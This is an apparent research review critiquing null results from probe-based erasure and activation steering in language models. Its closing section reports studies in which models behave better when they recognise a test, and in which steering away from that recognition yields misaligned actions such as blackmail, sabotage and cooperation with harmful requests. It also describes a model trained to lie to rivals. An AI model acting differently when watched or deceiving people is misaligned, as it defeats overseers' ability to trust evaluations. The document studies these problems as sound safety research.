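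In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Probes trained on one model were 66% accurate on others, slightly better than the 62.9% from always choosing the more common outcome. Deleting the probe's subspace changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, so they called the information "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no causal role. A yes-or-no probe has only one weight vector, so this subspace was presumably a single direction. They don't report in the main text whether a new probe could still predict correctness after the deletion.

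### A variable written twice

If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

Deleting the probe's direction ŵ sets the activation's component along ŵ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The original probe now gives the same reading on every input, but the variable may still be decodable from what remains with another probe.

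Jiang illustrates this with two coordinates. Let y be +1 or −1, and suppose the model writes it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first coordinate has the direction (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves (0, y). A new probe can still read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers use the first copy, accuracy collapses even though y is still available, but if they use the second, accuracy doesn't change even though the model depends entirely on y. No component has to compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads did, because the second copy already existed.

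The manipulation check is to train a new probe on the edited activations. Jiang did this with small models trained on three tasks. In the parity task, a model receives a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each point whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged, and in the bracket task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The models were transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state along the text instead of using attention. All had four layers and activations of 128 numbers.

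For Mamba on parity, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987, and a new one trained after the deletion reached 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. The deletion therefore failed to remove the variable in nearly every model, so its effect on task accuracy couldn't show whether the model needed that variable.

The original probe can't serve as this check, because deleting its direction guarantees that it fails. A change in the probe's reading also doesn't reliably predict a change in the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ablated small groups of them. Ablating features that mattered to the probe but not to the model's output shifted the probe's reading by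 24% and changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Ablating features that mattered to both shifted the reading by only 5% but changed 13% to 27% of the answers.

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, interpreted a null result of this kind more cautiously. They found a small set of neurons, under 1% of the total, that helped a probe distinguish AI-written from human text. Replacing these neurons' values with their averages left the probe's accuracy largely intact. Copying their values from AI-written texts into human ones changed the probe's classification only 1% to 8% of the time, but this was 10 to 16 times as often as copying random neurons did. They therefore attributed the null result to redundancy in the signal rather than to the neurons being irrelevant.

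### Deleting until no probe works

*Null It Out* warned in 2020 that deleting one classifier's direction is not enough, because new classifiers can often still recover the variable. The method introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), iterative nullspace projection or INLP, goes as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
2. Project out the direction or directions it uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
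4. Repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether a model needs a property. They deleted the whole subspace INLP found for that property from BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text around them, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As one control, they deleted the same number of random directions. As another, they gave the model back the true value of the property and retrained the layers after the deletion, to see whether losing the property could explain the drop in accuracy.

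The null result was for the beginnings and ends of phrases. Probes could identify these boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, and INLP reduced this to the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. BERT's word-prediction accuracy still rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% after deleting beginnings and 94.3% after deleting ends. Elazar and colleagues suggested that the model doesn't use the information at this point, just before word prediction, but may have used it earlier. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting beginnings and ends at the same point lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, and the middle layers mattered most. So although the probes could no longer identify the boundaries, the null result applied only to one layer and one kind of input.

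A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes amnesic probing as projecting out a single probe direction, but notes that the method assumes the erasure is effective. INLP can instead delete so much that the random control also destroys the model's performance. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. INLP needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, but BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so some of the projections must have overlapped. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word after removal, compared with 94.1% before.

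| Property deleted | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, the random deletions did more damage than INLP, so the large drops are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. LEACE deleted only 12 to 45 directions and did much less damage than INLP, but it did more damage than its random control in every case.

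LEACE deletes fewer directions because it makes the average activations equal instead of deleting a probe's direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every value of the variable. In the two-coordinate example, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Deleting the probe's direction, (1, 0), leaves them different, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Deleting the direction (1, 1)/√2 moves both averages to (0, 0), which removes both copies.

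Deleting the right direction is enough to stop every linear probe from detecting a variable with two values. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on class averages hid gender from linear probes about as well as many rounds of INLP. He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe retrained on the same data used to compute a LEACE deletion is bound to fail, so the manipulation check needs fresh data.

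### What the larger deletions did to the models

Jiang reports that deleting a single direction on the parity and permutation tasks removed between 0 and 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Deleting up to 100 directions with INLP removed 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

An appendix gives larger single-direction drops on parity, about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and Jiang doesn't reconcile them with the main figures. If these are percentage points of accuracy, the drops would be about twice as large as a share of the possible decline, since parity accuracy can fall only 50 points before reaching chance. The contrast may therefore be smaller than it appears from the main figures.

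These experiments are useful as a positive control because parity is the answer the model must give. A model that solves the task must carry parity in its last layer, where Jiang made most of these deletions, so a drop near zero there is a false negative. The large drops were also predictable, and they are little evidence of whether models use variables that aren't themselves the answer.

The table gives some of the averages over four training runs. "Accuracy lost" is the share of the model's margin above chance.

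| Task and model | Directions deleted, of 128 | New probe afterwards (chance) | Accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Permutation, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 98.1% | 2.1% |
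| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

In most combinations, at least one run reached the limit before a new probe fell to chance. The LSTM lost almost all its accuracy on parity even though a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's argument, this drop shows that the model depends on the deleted directions, but not that parity became unavailable.

Random deletion did no harm on parity even when it removed 100 of the 128 directions. It shrinks every signal instead of removing a particular one. With 100 directions deleted, a signal along one direction keeps on average 28/128 of its squared length, or about 47% of its length, which may be enough to tell odd from even. Bracket depth has 11 possible values, so the same shrinkage could easily blur neighbouring depths, and random deletion did much more damage there. The bracket results are clearer with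 only 32 directions deleted, especially for the transformer, which lost 83% against 4% for random directions. The LSTM lost 57% against 28%.

Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. On parity, deleting up to 256 of their 768 directions lowered performance by 71% and 89%, respectively, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. However, only four of the 16 erasures in these models reached chance, and results varied widely between runs. On brackets, deleting random directions lowered Pythia's performance by 42%. Jiang did not test whether INLP could fully remove a variable from a much larger model.

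### The erasure that cost nothing

In one of the four Mamba runs on parity, INLP needed to remove only 23 directions. A new probe then had an accuracy of 0.514, and the model still solved the task as well as before. This was the only run on any of the three tasks where erasure reduced probe accuracy to chance without hurting the model's performance.

The model must use parity at this layer, contrary to what the usual reasoning implies, because parity is the correct answer and only a normalisation step and the output head come afterwards. The data processing inequality, cited in the footnotes to *LEACE*, implies that a model's output can't contain more information about a variable than the activations it is computed from. If the model still gives the right answers, the edited activations must still contain parity in some form that the probe missed.

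Normalisation could make such a trace usable. Suppose that after the deletion, one coordinate is always 1 and another is randomly ±1 for even strings and ±3 for odd ones. The average activation is (1, 0) in both cases, so an ordinary linear probe learns nothing. Normalisation divides each activation by its length, which is √2 for even strings and √10 for odd ones. The first coordinate becomes 0.71 for even strings and 0.32 for odd ones, so a linear output head can separate the two.

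Rare extreme activations could also explain the result. They can make the two averages equal even if a simple cutoff would separate nearly all the other examples, and He and colleagues note that equal averages don't make every linear score uninformative. An experimental error is also possible, since this is a single run. Jiang tried small nonlinear probes but reports them only for intact activations, where linear probes already scored above 99%, so the nonlinear probes couldn't reveal a second copy of parity. Training a nonlinear probe on the edited activations from this run would be a better test.

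The null result supports the conclusion that this model can solve the task without the 23 directions INLP found, but not the broader conclusion that it can do so without parity information.

### Faults that produce false nulls

Activations may vary very little along a probe's direction. Experimenters usually rescale every coordinate to the same spread before training a probe, then convert the probe's weights back by dividing each one by its coordinate's original spread. Suppose two coordinates have spreads of 10 and 0.1, and the probe weights them equally after rescaling. The converted weights are in the ratio 0.1 to 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies. Deleting it changes activations with a typical size of 10 by only about 0.1.

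Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions, and disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below 3. For the pretrained Mamba on parity, the ratio averaged 1.0, so the 0.02% drop from deleting the probe's direction was uninformative. Deleting the larger subspace from the same model caused an 89% drop.

An experimenter can also mistakenly train the probe on one set of activations and edit another. Mamba's code returns each block's output separately from the running total that the block received, so saving only the running total gives the activations from one block too early. In Jiang's experiments, these differed from the intended activations by 31% in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end. The mismatch made it look as if no single direction mattered to the pretrained Mamba on the bracket task.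 When Jiang probed and edited the same activations, deleting one direction reduced performance by up to 46%.

That drop came from deleting the direction four layers before the end. At the final layer, where the probe was most accurate, deleting its direction caused a drop of only 0.7%. Testing only the layer with the best probe, which seems a natural choice, would therefore have given a near-null result.

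### Traces that a linear check misses

A probe trained on all the data can miss information that is still readable within subsets of it. He et al. used LEACE to remove signs of a chest tube from the representations of chest X-rays, but a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Later layers of a language model might similarly combine such a trace with other information, so an overall probe score at chance could be misleading.

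Later layers can also make a deleted property readable to linear probes again. When Elazar and colleagues deleted broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The deletion covered every token except BERT's special markers, so the later layers must have rebuilt the property from those markers or from traces the probes had missed. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deletes its direction at all 80 layers of a model to prevent later layers from writing to it again, but this does not guard against copies of the property in other directions.

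How thoroughly an edit removes a property may also affect how much the model's behaviour changes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) used separate probes to score edits to BERT, with 1 meaning that the edit fully achieved its aim. INLP scored only 0.33 in the final layer, and more complete edits generally changed behaviour more. However, the probes were not trained on activations with a property deleted, which may have lowered INLP's score. Retraining them after the edit would have avoided this problem.

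Even repeatedly retraining linear probes does not guard against nonlinear traces. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an experiment that kept deleting a variable from a toy network during training and regularly updated the deletion. Each update reduced the linearly encoded part of the variable, while the nonlinear part kept growing. This was a single run, and the network was learning to work around the deletion, which an already trained model can't do. Nonlinear erasure is also difficult. Jiang cites earlier work in which blocking one kind of nonlinear predictor failed to block another.

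## Steering a readable variable that does not move behaviour

Steering tests whether pushing a model's activations along a direction changes its behaviour, while deletion tests whether the model can do without the direction. Researchers often steer along a direction for a variable that a probe can read. Unless this steering could have changed the behaviour, a null result doesn't show that the model represents the variable without using it. Researchers tend to draw that conclusion whenever the behaviour stays the same, just as they do after a harmless deletion.

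### Building a steering vector

The most common steering vector is a difference of means. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of texts, such as true and false statements, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

The main alternative is to train a probe to tell the two sets apart and steer along its weights. For one standard probe, the Fisher discriminant, the weights are proportional to

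w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each set. The inverse gives more weight to coordinates that vary little within a set, because these separate the sets most reliably.

The probe's weight vector and the difference of means can point in very different directions. Suppose the averages of the two sets differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the variance within each set is 4 on the first coordinate and 0.04 on the second. The probe's weights are then in the ratio 0.25 to 25, so its output depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. If the activations are normally distributed, the probe correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one from each set, over 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% for the difference of means. But suppose the model's later layers respond only to the first coordinate. A push of length 1 moves that coordinate by 0.01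 along the probe's direction and by 0.71 along the difference of means. Steering with the more accurate probe would therefore have almost no effect, even though the model uses the variable.

### Wagers that stayed the same

*Representation Without Control* studied a model's risk-taking by testing for a pattern from human gambling, where people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled. The experimenters built a difference-of-means vector from 756 pairs of prompts, with one version in each pair describing an open outcome and the other a settled one. On the separate prompts for the gambling test, the settled version scored higher along this vector in 80.6% of pairs, so the distinction was readable.

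*Representation Without Control* steered Gemma 3 4B on 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at every dose, including the one negative dose, which should have lowered it. The median change was zero at every dose. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and a zero median doesn't rule out an effect on some prompts. If steering raised one wager in ten by 100 francs and left the rest unchanged, the median change would be zero and the average change 10 francs, similar to the reported results.

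As a positive control, the experimenters steered the model while it labelled each scenario as open or settled. It labelled 14.0% of scenarios settled without steering, 19.8% at a dose of +100 and 12.0% at −100. These shifts are in the expected direction, but accuracy stayed near 50%, the control used a slightly different vector, and some of its prompts contained the instruction twice. The control therefore provides little evidence that steering could have changed the wagers. The paper argues that the doses weren't too weak, because a negative dose should then at least have reversed the effect. But doses too weak to matter would produce only noise in both directions. The null result is therefore weak evidence even for the paper's claim, which is limited to a single layer and token position.

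### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran a much larger sweep on medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

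Liu tried 29 combinations of vector, layer and dose, including differences of means and probe weights, and none reliably raised accuracy on the test questions. The main method changed accuracy by −0.2 points on 1,273 questions, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. This result narrowly passed an equivalence test at a margin of 2.5 points, which Liu set in advance. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a single comparison would usually detect only effects of 3.7 points or more. Liu calculates that 29 results near zero would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ if the true effect were at least 2.5 points. That calculation seems to treat the results as independent, although they come from the same model, the same test questions and related vectors.

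Liu's positive control used the same code to steer refusals. At best, steering raised refusals from 4 to 9 on 50 borderline prompts. This shows that the code worked, but not that the experiment could detect a correction to several steps of reasoning, as Liu acknowledges. Another of Liu's experiments is a more useful control. In it, a small trained network made nonlinear adjustments to the activations at layer 16 and raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), which is some evidence that intervening at that layer can correct answers.

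To explain the null result, Liu compared the directions for three kinds of error. On average, about 88% of an error direction's squared length lay along a single shared axis that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Liu takes this to mean that the error signal is entangled with the computation that produces correct answers, so changing one disturbs the other. The overlap alone doesn't establish this, because an axis that separates right answers from wrong ones needn't help to produce either. Interventions provide better evidence. Steering along the shared axis lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, and deleting the direction for these errors lowered it by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions had little effect. Liu notes that correct reasoning might simply require the deleted direction. Either way, these results count against the idea that the direction is readable but has no effect.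 The null result supports only the narrower conclusion that adding a fixed vector of this kind doesn't correct the errors.

### Lies that steering did not turn into truths

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) steered models that lie in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation still recovered the true bit from the final layer with perfect accuracy.

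Jayabahu then added the direction of such a probe at four small doses, up to 8.6% of an activation's typical length. None of the 1,000 answers to rivals at each dose became truthful, which puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate at each dose. Among larger doses, up to 1.35 times the typical length, only the largest negative dose had any effect, making 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

This model never told rivals the truth without steering, so the test could only detect an increase. Jayabahu therefore also steered a version of Gemma that is prompted to lie and tells rivals the truth about a fifth of the time. Small doses again made no clear difference. At larger doses, the share of truthful answers when the true bit was 1 rose from 36.5% at the largest negative dose to 52.4% at a positive dose of 0.69 times the typical length, then fell to 43.1% at twice that dose. When the true bit was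 0, the model lied at every dose.

Another probe trained only on conversations with allies gave a stronger steering vector. With allies, the truth and the answer the model should give are always the same, so this probe could have learned to read either one. On conversations with rivals, its reading of the true bit at the final layer was almost perfectly backwards. The table shows, for cases where the true bit was 1, how much the share of truthful answers rose from a negative dose to a positive dose of the same size.

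| Layer, of 42 | Dose, relative to typical activation length | Probe trained on allies and rivals | Probe trained on allies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±0.46 | 42.7 points | 98.4 points |
| 32 | ±0.34 | 12.5 points | 45.2 points |
| 40 | All tested doses | At most 0.4 points | At most 3.6 points |

An experimenter who had tested only layer 40 would have found almost no effect from either vector. At layers 24 and 32, the probe that read the truth correctly was the weaker steering vector. The stronger vector may track the answer the model is about to give, but Jayabahu leaves open what it represents.

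### A positive control that failed

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studied what probes read while a model reasons in writing. In the paper's puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B often names several candidates before giving its final answer. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another probe, trained to read the model's final answer at the same point, was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

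Han and colleagues tested whether the readable candidate influenced the model by steering at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate, with a push 0.4 times the length of the activation. They had decided in advance to interpret the result only if steering towards another candidate at the point where the model writes its final answer could change that answer. It changed none of 400 answers. Steering just before wrong candidates did change the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the code was altering the model. The researchers still followed their rule and drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

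They then tried a cruder intervention. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its entire layer-20 activation with the one from just before it named another. The model named the other candidate in 70.0% of 397 cases. This happened in 8.6% of cases when the replacement came from a random position, and in 0.3% when they added noise of matching size. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

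Han and colleagues had set no bound on the effect in advance, so they don't conclude from this that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped activation. They also point out that the 70% is close to expected, since the whole activation must contain whatever the later layers need to write the next word.

This is a good example of how to report a failed instrument. The researchers chose the check before running the experiment and published the failure. They labelled the swap exploratory because they had designed it after seeing the failure, and committed to ending the causal experiments after the swap, whatever it showed. Without the check, the 20 changed tokens in 400 could easily have been reported as evidence that the model represents the candidate but barely uses it.

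### Better directions for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for steering. They used a family of directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a vector that adjusts strongly for variation within each set, as the Fisher discriminant does, and a large λ gives nearly the difference of means. To stop a direction from winning just by disrupting the model more, they compared all of them at strengths that changed its predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

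The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models at ten layers each. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means than those that worked best for probing. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two directions were about equally effective.

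A null result from steering along probe weights is therefore weaker evidence than one from a difference of means. Using probe weights could explain part of Jayabahu's result, since both vectors were probe weights. It can't explain the gambling result, which came from a difference of means, or the medical one, where Liu tried both methods.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for when steering works. For a small push v, the change in the total probability of tokens that express a concept is approximately

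σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here J converts a change in the activation into changes in the next-token scores, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three terms measure how much the push changes the output, how uncertain it is in this context whether the next token will express the concept, and whether the change favours the concept's tokens.

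If those tokens have total probability q, the middle term is √(q(1−q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% and 0.03 when q is 0.1%. With the other terms equal, the same push has about a sixteenth of the effect when q is 0.1%. This may be why Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma, which always lied to rivals, was harder to move than the version that sometimes told them the truth.

In four language models, Shafran and Geva found that a few dozen directions, out of thousands, accounted for most of the output's sensitivity, and that these directions varied with the context. They trained probes restricted to the 128 directions with the most influence on the output. These probes detected concepts with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but their steering scores were 17% to 118% higher, depending on the model. Ordinary probes therefore rely partly on directions that have little effect on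 the output. The restricted probes often steered only about as well as a difference-of-means vector, so a null result with that simpler vector isn't necessarily due to a poor choice of direction.

### Different kinds of steering failure

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses two measurements to distinguish kinds of failure. The first is whether the logit lens (a direct readout through the output layer) ranks the right token first. The second is whether it does so after a small trained network has transformed the activation.

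- If both measurements are low, Billa concludes that the model doesn't yet represent the concept at that layer and that no steering method can work.
- If only the trained network succeeds, the information is present in a form that the output layer can't read directly. A difference of means is likely to fail, but a nonlinear method might work.
- If the logit lens also succeeds, a difference of means should work.

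The highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted well how effective steering could be, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 simple concepts in each of five models. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained network scored above 70% on all five main tasks, while the logit lens scored zero and steering had no effect. Steering worked at later layers. For example, it could redirect prompts with the answer "London" towards "Paris" at layer 22, but not at the middle layer, where researchers commonly steer.

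The claim that no method can work in the first case is too strong, because the trained network's failure is itself a null result from one kind of probe. The second case may apply to the medical errors. When Liu tried to distinguish these errors from correct answers, the logit lens was 58.6% accurate and a probe was 81.5% accurate. The only method that raised accuracy was nonlinear. However, Billa's tests involve a single next token, while the medical answers follow long passages of reasoning. Late layers aren't always best, since Jayabahu's vectors worked at layers 24 and 32 but had little effect at layer 40.

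### Opposite effects that average to zero

Steering can have a large effect on individual inputs and none on the average. Suppose it raises the chance of a truthful answer by 20 points on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 30 points on the other 40%. The average change is

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0

In an extreme example from Jayabahu's experiments, a large positive dose at layer 24 made the model answer 1 every time, and a large negative dose made it answer 0 every time. Each bit was the correct answer in about half the trials, so the model answered truthfully about half the time under either dose. The overall rate of truthful answers was therefore almost the same for both doses, even though they produced opposite answers on every trial.

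Changes also partly cancelled out in Liu's experiments. The nonlinear method corrected 140 medical answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 36 from 244 changes. When Liu reran three of the other steering conditions, 38% to 56% of answers changed. But in some of these conditions, newly wrong answers outnumbered corrected ones by at least two to one, so the changes did not balance.

Steering with a difference-of-means vector often backfires. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which such vectors moved behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. Azizi and colleagues suspect that the cause is a small part of each vector, which lies along directions where the model's behaviour is most sensitive to change. When they steered along this part alone, the undesired token was more probable than the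 desired one on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Those rates don't measure backfiring exactly, because the undesired token may already have been more probable before steering. But removing the sensitive part, which made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, improved open-ended answers in all 25 conditions tested.

To detect cancellation, researchers can report how many individual answers change under steering, in an unsteered rerun, and with a random vector of the same size. They can also choose a feature of the inputs in advance and report results separately for each value of that feature, as Jayabahu did for the true bit.

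### What a null supports after a full sweep

A positive control for steering should target the same behaviour as the main experiment. In the gambling study, for example, the experimenters could build a vector from prompts on which the model bets high and prompts on which it bets low. If adding this vector changes the wagers, steering can work at that layer and token position, and the doses that work show what range to test. They could then test the vector for open and settled losses at the same layer, position and range of doses.

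Sweeping five layers and six doses means running 30 tests, and at a 5% false-positive rate about 1.5 would look significant by chance. To claim an effect, researchers should choose the best setting on one half of the prompts and test it on the other. To claim that no setting has an effect large enough to matter, they need all 30 to pass an equivalence test. Because all 30 must pass, they don't need to correct for multiple tests, but they do need more data, since 30 tests are less likely to all pass than any one alone.

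If the control works and every setting passes the equivalence test, researchers can conclude that adding this vector at the tested layers, positions and doses changes average behaviour on similar inputs by less than the margin. If few individual answers change, the small average effect is unlikely to be the result of opposite changes cancelling out. But the model may still use the variable through another direction or in a nonlinear form.

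Swapping whole activations between inputs that differ only in the variable is a broader test than steering. If the behaviour changes, something in the activation at that point influences it, and the null result from steering may only mean that the vector was poorly chosen. In Jayabahu's experiments, replacing whole activations flipped every answer, although steering along the accurate truth probe had almost no effect on the model that always lied. If a swap has no effect either, the variable may still influence behaviour through other token positions, so researchers would have to repeat the swap there before concluding that the model doesn't use the variable.

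## Suppressing a model's sense that it is being tested

Language models can often tell a safety test from ordinary use, and some behave better when they recognise a test. Their good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of how they will behave with real users. To find out whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test, developers use steering to suppress that recognition and rerun the test. If bad behaviour becomes more common, recognition may have been reducing it. If the rate of bad behaviour doesn't change, developers take the null result as a sign that the good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test.

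When developers steer a model to suppress its sense that it is being tested, they hope its rate of bad behaviour won't change, just as they hope for a null result in unlearning. A weak experiment is therefore more likely to produce the result they want. The rate stays the same if the steering fails to suppress the model's recognition of the test, and also if the steering works but the model still behaves well.

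### Two Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes steering with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the assistant as being tested and one describing it as talking with a user. The experimenters steered away from each vector at every token, at strengths tuned to give the largest visible effect without making the text incoherent.

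The main test had 100 scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. There were also two other tests.

| Test | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
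| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, every vector made the model less likely to mention being tested, and some also produced misaligned actions. As a control, the experimenters steered along ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced such mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the same scenarios.

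Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but took the smaller effects elsewhere as a sign that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned". Those smaller effects are hard to interpret. The sabotage results may show no change, because one bad action in 50 is 2%, and seeing none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. In the financial test, the model rarely mentioned a test even before suppression, so there may have been less recognition to suppress.

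A better argument for the final model is that the same method increased misaligned actions more in an earlier version saved during training, in some cases to a rate above Claude Sonnet 4's. Since the method could produce a large effect in a closely related model, it is less likely that the effect on the final model was small only because the steering was weak.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar experiment. This time all the vectors came from pairs of prompts, and the experimenters applied them at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the average length of a middle-layer activation. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving it.

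In automated audits, where another model puts Claude through many scenarios, steering against one of the test vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misaligned actions stayed near zero under every vector. Steering did not significantly change scores on biology questions, so there was no sign that the model had been underperforming on purpose.

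Anthropic then checked whether steering had suppressed the model's recognition that the blackmail scenario was a test. The experimenters used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe in words what another model's activations represent. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the model as aware of the test if any description suggested awareness. Steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of a test, but unstated awareness remained fairly common. The model may therefore often still have recognised the test when it produced the null result for blackmail.

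Counting an answer if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test could also exaggerate the remaining awareness. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

of answers from a model with no awareness at all. Running the oracle on ordinary conversations would show how often this happens.

### The bookshelf vector

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, repeated Anthropic's method on the open-weight model GLM-5 in 2026. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team used a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. They steered at all layers and monitored its mathematics and tool-use scores to check that it still worked.

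One control vector came from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often said it was in an evaluation. This vector affected blackmail about as much as one built to suppress test recognition. The effect sizes are uncertain because Smith's article is an AI-generated summary and gives no exact rates.

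Here the null result is of a different kind, because the target vector has an effect, but no larger than a control's. The experimenters can't attribute the effect to test recognition, but they can't rule that out either. The bookshelf vector, a control, changed how often GLM-5 mentioned an evaluation, so it may have affected blackmail partly by changing whether the model recognised the test. Since a vector made from a pair of sentences unrelated to testing can still affect test recognition, experimenters should measure recognition under the control vectors as well as the target.

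Side effects like these also make an ordinary null result, where the rate stays the same, weaker evidence, because an unrelated effect of the vector could cancel the effect of suppressing the model's recognition of the test. According to Smith, the institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detect real changes in behaviour under test, but wants more evidence.

### How many controls, and at what dose

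To claim that a vector's effect is specific, experimenters have to show that few other vectors do as much. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, calculate this from the target's rank among the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of controls)

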